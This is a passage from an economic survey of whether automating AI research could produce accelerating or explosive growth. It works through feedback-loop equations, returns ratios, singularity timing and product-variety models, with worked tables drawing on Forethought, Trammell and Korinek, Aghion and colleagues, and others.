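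*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, explains the threshold with an example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output each period, and a tenth of the output becomes new input. Inputs then grow by 1 percent per period. If doubling the inputs to 400 also doubles output, to 40, inputs still grow by 1 percent. If the doubling instead raises output to 80, inputs grow by 2 percent, so the next doubling comes sooner even though it takes twice as many new units.

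In the software loop, whenever efficiency grows at rate g, the growth rate itself rises at rate (λ−β)g. Starting from an initial growth rate g₀, the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β)g₀t)

If r is below 1, λ−β is negative and the growth rate falls towards zero, although efficiency never stops improving. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at the rate g₀. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and both it and efficiency become infinite at

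t* = 1 / (g₀(λ−β))

The table shows software efficiency when growth starts at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, and β = 1. In the column without feedback, the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

| Year | No feedback | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
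| 5 | 6 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 243 | 22,026 | – |

The loop has a large effect even when r is too low for a singularity. After ten years with r = 0.8, growth has slowed to a third of its initial rate, but efficiency has risen 243-fold, compared with 11-fold for the fixed workforce.

In this loop, Ord's r, the exponent on A in the equation for Ȧ, is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when the returns ratio is, but r and the ratio are equal only when β = 1 or when r and the ratio are both 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1.

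Setting R = CA leaves out human researchers, which is reasonable once AI systems far outnumber them. It also treats every gain in efficiency as an equal gain in workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that whether this is right depends on what A measures. If A measures how cheaply a company can run a model of a given ability, the assumption holds because halving the cost doubles the number of copies the company can run. If A measures how cheaply a company can train such a model, better software yields more capable researchers instead of more of them. The equation then holds only if their effective number rises in proportion to A, which the paper calls a potentially questionable assumption. If doubling A multiplied the effective workforce by only 1.41, a singularity would require r above 2. If greater ability counted for more than greater numbers,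 a singularity could occur with r below 1.

### A singularity's date depends on more than r

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) rewrite λ−β as β(r−1), where r = λ/β. The sign of r−1 determines whether a singularity occurs, while its date also depends on β and the initial growth rate. The cases below all have r = 1.2 and start at 100 percent growth a year, but they differ in λ and β.

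| λ | β | Years to singularity | Years to singularity with ten times the workforce | Years to thousandfold efficiency, original workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

In the fourth column, automation multiplies the research workforce by ten before the loop begins, which multiplies the initial growth rate by 10^λ. A high λ therefore brings the singularity forward both by enlarging this initial jump and, with r fixed, by strengthening the feedback afterwards. The jump makes growth about four times as fast with λ = 0.6 and about nine times as fast with λ = 0.96.

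Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separates the same two effects. It first argues that full automation would soon supply far more AI systems doing research than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be much faster than today. Whether progress then accelerates further is a separate question that depends on r.

The jump could be much larger than tenfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI agents in one set of research tests used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. But the estimate counts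 all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, and it assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

The last column of the table matters because r can't stay above 1 forever. Software must eventually approach some physical or computational limit, so Forethought treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve. If efficiency can improve by a factor of F before r falls below 1, the loop can multiply the growth rate by at most F^(λ−β). For a thousandfold improvement, that maximum is only 1.4 in the first row, 2 in the second and 3 in the third.

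So if the limit were a thousandfold improvement, then in every row the loop would speed up progress less than the initial tenfold increase in researchers does. Progress also slows only gradually as r falls below the threshold. Keeping β = 0.5 but lowering λ to 0.4 gives r = 0.8 and no singularity, but efficiency still improves a thousandfold in 10 years, compared with 5 years when r = 1.2.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

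*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* models the loop with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. A recent estimate is that software improvements halve the computation needed for training in 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, growth becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

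Li and colleagues use the same parameters and get a singularity after 16.65 months, which seems to come before the tenfold speed-up. But the two papers use the 4.5-month doubling time differently. Li and colleagues use it to set the initial growth rate, and because growth accelerates immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months.

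Growth reaches ten times its initial rate when nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed, whatever the parameters. In this example, progress then goes from ten times its original speed to infinite speed in about two months. The tenfold speed-up might be a usable prediction, but the acceleration after it can't be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that economists have tested equations of this kind against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example.

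The calculation also leaves out the initial jump in workforce. Adding a tenfold jump multiplies growth by 10^1.40, or 25, and brings Li and colleagues' singularity forward from 16.65 months to 20 days. This is hard to believe, and the most likely cause is the value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

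Halving both λ and β leaves their ratio, r, unchanged at 1.39, but the singularity then comes after 33 months without the jump and 6.6 months with it. Past data constrain the ratio much more tightly than λ or β separately, so a forecast of the date is much less certain than a forecast that a singularity will happen at all.

Even if the parameters were known exactly, they might not give an exact date for the singularity. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as software gets better. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the range of likely dates widens with the size of each improvement. If each one adds 1 percent to efficiency, the singularity comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each one doubles efficiency, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

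They also ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how strong an acceleration to test for, which makes the task unusually easy. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them to keep the chance of error to 5 percent, which takes about 6.6 months on average. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs nine, by which time about 17 months have passed and less than two months remain on average.

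The company can also delay or prevent the singularity by moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety or products. Moving a constant share only delays it. When λ = 1.40, for example, moving half of them makes the singularity take 2.6 times as long. A share that grows with software efficiency can prevent it. Li and colleagues calculate that growth would be only exponential if the share reached 47 percent when software was ten times as efficient, and 85 percent when it was a thousand times as efficient. In their model, a fixed delay before new software joins the workforce also prevents the singularity, whatever the value of r.

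### Feedback through investment

Research can also enlarge its workforce by making the economy richer, since a richer economy can buy more machines. This loop doesn't require any improvement in AI software. Aghion and colleagues analyse it with one equation for the production of goods and another for research. With a constant population, and with A now standing for technology in the whole economy, the equations are

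Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Ȧ/A = δ K^ξ A^(−β)

Y is output, K is capital (the stock of machines, buildings and equipment) and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is the percentage rise in output from one percent more capital, and ξ is the percentage rise in the speed of research from the same increase. Aghion and colleagues follow a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which α reflects the share and importance of the production tasks that machines do. Similarly, ξ reflects the extent to which machines do research. If they do all of it, capital takes the place of research effort and ξ = λ.

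Suppose the economy invests a constant share of output. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which eventually raises capital by 1 percent. That extra capital raises output by another α percent, which eventually raises capital by another α percent, and so on. In total, capital rises by 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1−α), percent. With α at about its present value of 1/3, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1.5 percent.

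Capital therefore grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

Ȧ/A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth ends in a singularity if

ξ/(1−α) > β

When machines do all research, ξ equals λ and the condition becomes r > 1−α, so the returns ratio r has to exceed the exponent on human labour in production, about two thirds today. Trammell and Korinek's economy-wide value of r is one third, so automating research alone would not be enough. Machines would also have to take over enough of production to raise α above two thirds. If machines did only half of research, so that ξ = λ/2, α would have to exceed five sixths.

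As machines do more of production, the r needed for a singularity falls. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines did all of it, any positive returns to capital in research would lead to a singularity, however quickly ideas got harder to find. Scarce natural resources raise the required r only slightly at first. If land and other resources keep a 5 percent share of income, α can rise to 0.95, and fully automated research needs an r of only 0.05. If resources became a tighter constraint and their share rose far enough, growth would slow again.

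If α measures the extent of automation, capital's share of income and the growth rate should both have risen steadily since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over production tasks. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that neither did for most of the twentieth century. This doesn't invalidate the condition, which concerns exponents, but it makes it harder to say how much automation would raise α from one third to two thirds.

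The derivation above simplifies by assuming that capital keeps up with output. In an accelerating economy, capital falls behind because machines take time to build. Aghion and colleagues published a proof of the condition in 2019, but Philip Trammell found an error in it and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced at Jones's request.

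The new proof replaces A and K with a = A^β and k = K^(1−α). This removes each variable's own diminishing returns, so that each now grows according to the size of the other:

ȧ ∝ k^(ξ/(1−α))

k̇ ∝ a^(1/β)

The product of the two exponents, ξ/((1−α)β), measures how much the loop amplifies a change as it passes from technology to capital and back. As before, growth reaches a singularity when this product is above 1. If α, ξ and β are all one half, for example, the product is 2. Depreciation of the machines subtracts an amount proportional to k from the second equation, but the feedback eventually grows faster than that, so depreciation can't prevent the singularity.

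### When the feedback is too weak

Trammell and Korinek also work out what happens when machines take over research but production still depends on people. In the long run, output is then proportional to AL, technology multiplied by the number of workers. Because the capital available for research grows with output, research effort is proportional to AL as well. If population grows at rate n and technology at rate g, research effort grows at n + g. Steady growth requires λ(n + g) = βg, which gives

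g = n λ/(β−λ) = n r/(1−r)

With human researchers, the long-run rate of technology growth was nr. When r is one third, automating research raises that rate from one third of population growth to one half. If population grew by 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If population stopped growing, technology growth would still fade to zero.

Automation raises the long-run rate by a factor of 1/(1−r), which depends heavily on r. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of r = 3/5 from Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for a decline in average researcher ability as the profession expanded. This might be the better figure for AI, because a company can copy its most capable model instead of hiring less able people. With r = 3/5, automation would raise the long-run rate from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

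The same formula applies to the software loop when hardware grows at a steady rate, with hardware growth replacing n. If hardware doubles every ten months and r = 0.8, software efficiency would almost double each year without the loop and improve about 28-fold a year in the long run with it. Growth below the threshold can therefore be fast, even though it remains exponential and produces no singularity. But hardware could hardly keep doubling that quickly for long.

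### Combining software, hardware and the wider economy

A company's AI workforce depends on its software, the quality of its chips and how many chips it has. AI research can improve all three, so no single feedback loop has to produce a singularity on its own. If doubling the research workforce eventually yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance, together they yield 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and growth accelerates. Forethought therefore adds up the loops' returns ratios and checks whether the total exceeds 1.

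Forethought gave the software loop alone roughly a 50 percent chance of accelerating. Adding AI-designed improvements to chips raised this to about 75 percent, and adding robots that build chips and chip factories raised it to about 90 percent. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to partial automation in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, which the model represents with a β for each sector. The technological loop runs directly between the research sectors. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for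 more research.

A simplified version shows how these parts add up. If machines do a share f of the tasks in a field, and doubling machine effort multiplies total effort by 2^f, then that doubling eventually doubles the field's technology f × r times, where r is the returns ratio. The table uses an r of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and one third for all other technology, and assumes that spending on chips rises in line with output.

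| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | How it enlarges the AI workforce | Doublings returned per doubling of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | More AI researchers per chip | f × 1 |
| Hardware research | Better chips | f × 5 |
| Other research | Higher output pays for more chips | f × 1/3 |
| Production of goods and services | Higher output pays for more chips | f × 1 |

Growth explodes if the last column adds up to more than 1. With these numbers, the threshold is 20 percent automation if machines work only in hardware research, about 17 percent if they work in both software and hardware research, and about 14 percent if they work in all four areas.

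Hardware has the lowest threshold of any single field because of its high returns ratio. According to Trammell and Korinek, chip efficiency has historically grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving it, which implies r = 5 if chip research did not benefit from progress in other industries. That assumption is doubtful, particularly in a model about how sectors help one another. Forethought also points out that the figure of 5 counts all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60 percent of them, the ratio for thinking alone is about 3, and the threshold for hardware rises from 20 to 33 percent. Forethought then adjusts the ratio up, because better chips can also train more capable models, and down, because easy improvements run out and chips may be nearing fundamental limits. It concludes only that the ratio is well above 1.

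A singularity can still be decades or centuries away when automation is above the threshold. Suppose chips improve by 40 percent a year, close to the recent growth in computing performance per dollar, and hardware research has λ = 1 and β = 0.2. If machines do 25 percent of the research and the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed, the condition holds with a feedback exponent of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and the singularity is 50 years away. At 21 percent automation it is 250 years away, and at 100 percent it is about three years away.

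Davidson and colleagues get a much earlier date from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Five percent may be enough because, in the table, full automation of software research already contributes 1, exactly the threshold, and the other three rows add 0.32 in total, mostly from hardware. On these numbers, the total would stay above 1 as long as the returns ratio for software was above about 0.68, so this route to a singularity doesn't need a software loop that can explode on its own.

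The simulation assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, so more work on the tasks machines can do makes up for a shortage of people on the rest. In the simplified version, when machines do 5 percent of hardware research tasks and people do the rest, a millionfold increase in machine effort doubles total research effort. If every project instead needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, making that 5 percent instantaneous and free would speed up research by only about 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

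## Second-generation fully endogenous models: more researchers, more products

First-generation and semi-endogenous models both treat research as a single pool of effort, R, that improves a single technology, A. In practice, researchers work on separate products, and an engineer who improves cameras does little to improve washing machines. In second-generation models, a larger economy has enough customers to support more products, and the additional researchers work on the added products.

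A minimal version of the idea production function is

Ȧ/A = δ (R/N)^λ

where N is the number of products and A is now the quality of the average product, or the efficiency with which companies make it. The equation has no β, so a team of constant size improves its product by the same percentage every year, as in a first-generation model. But growth depends on research effort per product, so if R and N both double, the growth rate stays the same.

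More variety also makes people better off, because they can find products that suit them better. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, assume that a product loses about 4 percent of its sales if its price rises by 1 percent. This makes income per person proportional to A × N^(1/3), so doubling the number of products raises real income by 26 percent even if the same people make them. When they fit their model to the United States, with population and the number of products both growing by 1 percent a year, variety contributes 0.33 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in consumption per person, and better products contribute the other 1.67. *The Rise of Niche Consumption* uses data on household purchases and finds a similar gain from variety, about half a percent a year in the categories the data cover.

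These models therefore predict a smaller slowdown than semi-endogenous ones when the population stops growing. In the US calibration, growth falls only from 2 to 1.78 percent a year, whereas in a semi-endogenous model without automation it gradually falls to zero.

Researchers could also join existing teams instead of starting new products. The usual explanation for why they don't is that inventors need a monopoly to recover the cost of inventing. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* gives pencil brands as an example. Few people use pencils to express their personality, but many kinds exist because each maker needs a little market power to profit from its design.

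### What the number of products depends on

Applying the model to AI researchers requires an assumption about N, the number of products. Companies keep launching products until a launch costs as much as the profits they expect from it, so N depends on what a launch requires.

If launching a product mainly requires research, and AI systems do that research, the number of products, N, grows in proportion to the AI workforce. If it requires a fixed quantity of goods, such as a factory of a given size, N grows with the economy's output. If it requires a fixed amount of human work, such as selling the product or getting it approved by a regulator, N can grow only as fast as the human population.

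The table gives the growth rate of income per person, in percent a year, compounded continuously. It assumes that research effort doubles every ten months, the pace of recent growth in AI chips, while the human population stays constant. It also assumes that income per person initially grows by 2 percent a year, that λ = 1, and that the number of products adjusts immediately.

| Year | Products grow with research effort | Products grow with output | Products grow with human population |
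|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 51 | 128 |
| Long run | 30 | 83 | no limit |

If the number of products grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, growth jumps to 30 percent a year and stays there. Each product still improves by only 2 percent a year, and the rest comes from growth in the number of products. This is close to the 28 percent long-run rate of the semi-endogenous model with r = 1/3, because the exponent on the number of products is also one third. For the same reason, a single tenfold increase in research effort eventually multiplies income per person by 2.15 in both models and leaves long-run growth unchanged.

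If the number of products grows with output, research effort per product rises until output grows as fast as research effort, at 83 percent a year. If the number of products grows with the human population instead, it doesn't rise with the additional research, and the model turns back into a first-generation one.

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* cites studies finding that the number of US firms has grown in line with population, research workers per firm have stayed roughly stable, and revenue per firm has risen with productivity. Revenue per firm would not have risen if the number of firms had kept pace with output, so launching a product probably doesn't take a fixed quantity of goods. These data are less helpful for telling whether a launch takes research work or other human work, because people did both. With AI researchers, the kind of work a launch takes becomes the most important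 question in the model. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues assume that a launch takes a fixed amount of labour. They note that if launches became more expensive relative to profits, fewer companies would enter, research per product would rise, and growth would explode.

Such a shortage of new products seems likely if people still make and sell them. If research effort doubles every ten months, it grows 4,096-fold in ten years. The average US establishment, which the paper treats as one product, has 18 employees. With 4,096 times as many establishments and the same number of workers, there would be one employee for every 226 establishments. That is conceivable for software but not for restaurants or factories, unless machines also do nearly all the work there. Otherwise a shortage of people would limit the number of products long before then, and more AI researchers would have to work on each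 existing product.

The same assumption determines what happens when output funds the AI researchers, so that research effort is proportional to output. If the number of products grows with research effort or output, research effort per product stays constant. Income growth then rises only from 2 to 3 percent a year, because product variety now expands along with the economy. If the number of products instead depends on a constant human population, research effort per product rises with income, which creates the same feedback that produces a singularity after 50 years in a first-generation model.

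### Why investors may hold research back

Even with unlimited AI researchers, somebody has to want to pay for their work. Many second-generation models are "Schumpeterian", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products destroy the businesses built on old ones. In these models an innovator earns monopoly profits only until somebody else invents something better. If the monopoly earns a profit π each year, the interest rate is i, and rivals replace the innovator at an average rate of h times a year, then an innovation is worth

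V = π / (i + h)

Suppose an innovation costs $100 million to develop and earns $15 million a year. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a 10 percent annual rate of replacement, it is worth $15 million / 0.15, or $100 million, so investors break even. If the supply of researchers then grows and innovations start arriving twice as fast, the replacement rate rises to 20 percent, the value of an innovation falls to $60 million, and investors withdraw until innovation slows to its original pace. The additional researchers don't permanently raise that pace unless they make innovations cheaper to develop.

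If AI cuts the development cost to $60 million, investors can break even with innovations arriving twice as fast. But cheaper research also attracts companies with new products, which compete for the same customers. If competition reduces each product's profit to $9 million a year, an innovation is worth $60 million at the old pace, so growth doesn't speed up.

Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models, known as "lab equipment" models, already assume that capital does all the research. Economists adopted the assumption because it simplifies the mathematics, without worrying that it would cause explosive growth. It doesn't, because growth in these models is limited by the incentive to innovate rather than by the supply of researchers. If innovation kept accelerating, the expected life of each monopoly would shrink towards zero, and nobody would pay to innovate.

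The strength of this brake depends on the cost of research relative to the profit from it. In lab equipment models, the two typically rise together as technology advances, so the pace settles down. If AI kept making research cheaper relative to profits, the pace could keep rising. The brake applies only to research that has to pay for itself through a temporary monopoly. A government could fund research without relying on monopoly profits, and a company has less to fear from the next invention if it expects to replace its own product than if it expects a rival to replace it.

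Even if technology improved steadily, economic growth could accelerate. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines also did all production, they could build more machines, and would do so faster as technology improved. Output would then grow double-exponentially. If technology improved by 2 percent a year, the growth rate of output would itself grow by 2 percent a year, doubling about every 35 years.

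### When faster AI discourages human researchers

Partly automating research could even slow growth down. The appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion and colleagues, presents a model in which each innovation has two stages. In the first, a new general-purpose technology arrives as a by-product of people's experience with the previous one. In the second, human researchers invent a product that puts it to use. If the first stage finishes at an average rate of μ times a year and the second at a rate of h, a full cycle takes 1/μ + 1/h years on average. The growth rate is then

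g = ln γ / (1/μ + 1/h)

where γ is the factor by which each new technology multiplies productivity. If γ = 1.5 and each stage takes ten years, growth is 2 percent a year. AI that made the first stage instantaneous would double this to 4 percent if human researchers carried on as before.

Human researchers might not continue, because AI could make inventing products less profitable. An innovator's monopoly is safe until the next general-purpose technology arrives. Once AI supplies that technology immediately, rivals can start work on a replacement sooner. Inventing then pays less, so more people take jobs in production and the second stage, product development, slows down. Aghion and colleagues conclude that human research would eventually fall to zero and growth would taper off.

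Their equations seem to support only a milder version of this. As the first stage approaches zero length, the reward for research approaches its level in an ordinary one-stage model, where some people normally still do research, so growth can fall but need not disappear. For example, with γ = 1.5 and a 5 percent interest rate, some values of the other parameters give annual growth of 0.73 percent when the first stage takes ten years and 0.58 percent when it takes no time. In the published chapter, Aghion and colleagues state the conclusion more cautiously, as something AI "could possibly" do.

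They also describe two ways the worst outcome could be avoided. If machines could do the second stage too, growth could again become explosive. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, companies will lose interest in paying for it once there are few human researchers to use the results, so AI would never become fast enough to do the full damage. The model is best read as a warning about the period when AI does some kinds of research and people do the rest.

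### The gains from making fewer products

Trammell considers the semi-endogenous explanation more likely, but examined what automation would do if the second-generation one were right. Trammell noticed that nearly all second-generation models have a strange implication that growth theorists seem to have missed.

With a constant population, these models produce exponential growth without any new products. This is a good outcome only if more or better versions of existing products can make up for the missing variety. But the models also assume that a product improves faster when more researchers work on it. So an economy could discard some of its products, move their researchers to the remaining ones, and soon be richer than before.

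The table shows how soon, using the formula above with λ = 1, a constant population and products that initially improve by 2 percent a year. The last column gives the time until income catches up with where it would have been without the cut.

| Share of products kept | Immediate fall in income | Improvement of remaining products (percent a year) | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 21 percent | 4 | 12 years |
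| 1/10 | 54 percent | 20 | 4.3 years |
| 1/100 | 78 percent | 200 | 9 months |
| 1/1,000 | 90 percent | 2,000 | 6 weeks |

The more an economy cuts its product range, the sooner it makes up for the lost output. If it could keep shrinking the range towards zero, it could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. This holds even when parallel research has strongly diminishing returns. With λ = 0.5, an economy makes up for the lost output in 8.5 years if it keeps one product in a hundred, and in a year and a half if it keeps one in ten thousand.

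The gain is literally infinite only if products are infinitely divisible and researchers can switch instantly between them. Trammell accepts that neither condition is realistic, but points out that the gain remains very large without them. In a later paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), Trammell estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking product variety to early modern levels would improve welfare by as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by about 100.

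If such gains existed, somebody should have collected at least some of them, because a country, a large firm or a philanthropist could have subsidised research on a narrow range of products at any time. Either the world has overlooked an enormous opportunity for generations or, as the 2026 paper concludes, product proliferation is not the main reason that growth has stayed steady.

The deepest cuts in the table depend on an implausible view of what people want. Under the standard formula, losing 99.9 percent of all products reduces income by 90 percent, whichever products they are, and enough improvement in the rest makes up for it. But better cameras can't replace food or medicine. This objection is much weaker for modest cuts, such as halving the number of kinds of pencil, and in the table the gains from halving the product range make up for the loss in only 12 years.

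A defender could build this objection into the model by assuming that people tire of having more of the same products. Trammell thinks such a model might work but would need careful tuning. As people tire of existing products, they become willing to give up more and more of them for new ones. Each percentage increase in variety would then add more to measured growth than the last, so growth would accelerate. To prevent this, new products would have to start out less and less efficient, or arrive at a falling percentage rate, by roughly enough to offset this effect.

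*Growth Without Scale Effects* avoids the problem by assuming that additional researchers on the same product soon achieve almost nothing. The 2026 paper calls this assumption empirically questionable and close to presupposing the result the model is supposed to explain.

### An explosion without more researchers

If the world really has overlooked this opportunity, AI researchers might be able to take it without outnumbering people. Suppose there are as many AI researchers as human ones. The humans stay spread evenly over all products, while the AI researchers all work on just 1 percent of them. Those products now get 101 times as much research effort as before, so with λ = 1 they improve by 202 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

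Consumers give up no variety in this example. After one year, the chosen products are 7.4 times better relative to the rest, consumers spend four fifths of their money on them, and income per person is 71 percent higher than it would have been otherwise. After two years, it is about 12 times higher. If the same AI researchers had spread across all products, they would have raised growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, and income after two years would have been only 4 percent higher.

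Trammell describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI researchers cause very fast growth just because they can coordinate. They can't copy themselves or build anything, and they are no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Human researchers work for many separate companies, each of which wants its own patent or trade secret, so much of their effort goes into reinventing things. One organisation running millions of AI researchers could assign them all to a few products.

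Trammell finds this much less plausible than the alternative, that research on any one product has severely diminishing returns. That seems right, since it's hard to believe that concentrating today's researchers could make ordinary goods seven times better in a year. But the scenario matters for forecasting because second-generation models have a reputation for predicting that automated research would change little, and most of them predict this only if AI researchers spread out across products as human researchers do.

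### How other second-generation models respond

Some economists have extended these models to answer other objections, which also affects this one. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, addresses the objection that constant growth requires β to be exactly zero, which would be an unlikely coincidence. In Peretto's model, growth is constant for a range of parameter values.

Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the knowledge that companies build up has increasing returns for the economy as a whole, so each advance makes a larger percentage difference than the last. Companies become more profitable, which attracts new companies with new products. The new companies take part of each existing company's market until its own returns to innovation are constant again. If returns are decreasing instead, profits fall and entry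 adjusts the other way.

This removes the coincidence but, according to Trammell, worsens the problem of excess variety. When returns are increasing, only the arrival of new products stops growth from accelerating. Trammell credits Davidson with noticing in 2021 that, for most parameter values, Peretto's model gives hyperbolic growth if the range of products stays fixed, even without any increase in total research. AI researchers would then only have to stop adding products, without abandoning existing ones, to produce hyperbolic growth.

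Massari and Peretto's own data suggest this case. They study how growth in a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution returned to its long-run rate after disturbances. In their model, increasing returns make growth converge more slowly when it is further from that rate, and they find this pattern. The evidence is indirect, since other things can also slow a country's recovery from a large shock, but it does not help defend the model against Trammell.

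*Resetting the Innovation Clock* addresses a different problem. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that researchers in many fields have become steadily less productive. This contradicts the simple formula, in which a team of constant size keeps improving its product at a constant rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues accept that every product eventually runs out of possible improvements, but argue that new products restart the process. Camera makers developed film cameras from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras, until little was left to improve. Digital cameras then gave them sensors, image processing and software to work on.

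In the US calibration, a company can improve its product for a little over four years on average. The product's quality then stays fixed while the average quality of all products keeps rising. When its quality falls to 87 percent of that average, the company closes and a new one enters at the same relative quality, with a new kind of product that it can improve. Ideas get harder to find within every product line, but the economy still grows at a constant rate with a constant number of researchers.

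This is a good answer to the evidence on individual fields, and Trammell accepts that the evidence doesn't rule it out. But it relies on new products starting close to the current average quality. If they started at a fixed quality, the gains from improving older products would disappear along with the companies that made them. Lasting growth would then come only from increasing variety, which needs a growing population, as in a semi-endogenous model. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues support their assumption about where products start with evidence that newer US manufacturing plants are more productive than earlier ones were. But the model also assumes that inventing a fundamentally new product will always take the same amount of work, which this evidence doesn't show. Ideas would still be getting harder to find if, for example, the successor to the digital camera took more work to invent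 than the digital camera did.

New product lines do not by themselves remove the gains from making fewer products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues address this problem by capping how fast any product can improve, and they thank Trammell and Jones for pointing it out.

The model also predicts, unusually, that AI's effect on long-run growth depends on whether it reduces the cost of launching new products or the cost of improving old ones. In the calibration, products that still have room for improvement get better by about 4.4 percent a year, and this rate is proportional to the ratio of launch cost to improvement cost. If AI halved the cost of improving products, the rate would double and long-run growth in consumption per person would rise from 2 to about 6.4 percent a year. If AI instead cut the cost of launching products by a quarter, growth would fall to about 0.9 percent, because more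 companies would enter and divide up the market, and each would gain less from improving its product. If AI reduced both costs by the same proportion, long-run growth would not change, although consumers would have more products to choose from.

The paper finds the same asymmetry for government policy. A 10 percent subsidy for improving products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while a 10 percent subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by about 0.43 points. The ceiling would eventually stop cheaper improvement from raising growth. But Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues require only that the ceiling be high enough not to affect today's economy, so the model doesn't determine how much faster AI could make products improve.

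## Limits on parallel research and on the speed of the feedback loop

Semi-endogenous models explain twentieth-century growth by assuming that ideas get harder to find. The same record also fits an economy in which ideas got no harder to find but adding researchers in parallel contributed almost nothing, which means β = 0 and λ close to 0 in the idea production function. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by ten, progress would surge before growth faded under the first explanation, but would barely surge under the second.

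### A ceiling on the growth rate

*Growth Without Scale Effects* contains the original version of this idea. In Young's model, a company pays for its next product with labour, and the labour it needs is

F = f e^(μq)

where q is the quality of the new product divided by the quality of the old one, and f and μ are constants. Because q is in the exponent, each equal step in quality multiplies the cost.

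The table shows what happens when μ = 2, a product generation lasts 20 years, and quality currently rises by half in each generation. Growth rates here and below compound continuously.

| Labour per product (today = 1) | Quality gain per generation | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0-fold | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.4-fold | 10.6 |

Companies in the model never choose the options in the lower rows. If 1 percent better quality raises sales by 3 percent, a company improves its product until another 1 percent of quality would require 3 percent more labour. With these numbers, the company stops at a 1.5-fold gain whatever the size of the market, so a larger economy gets more products instead of faster improvement.

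Young took the idea of parallel solutions from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of ships. Gilfillan wrote in 1935 that inventors often reach the same goal at about the same time, whether by the same means or by quite different ones. He found 20 ways to guide a piston rod in a 1901 book. The 20 inventors had all solved the same problem, so their combined work did not make engines 20 times better.

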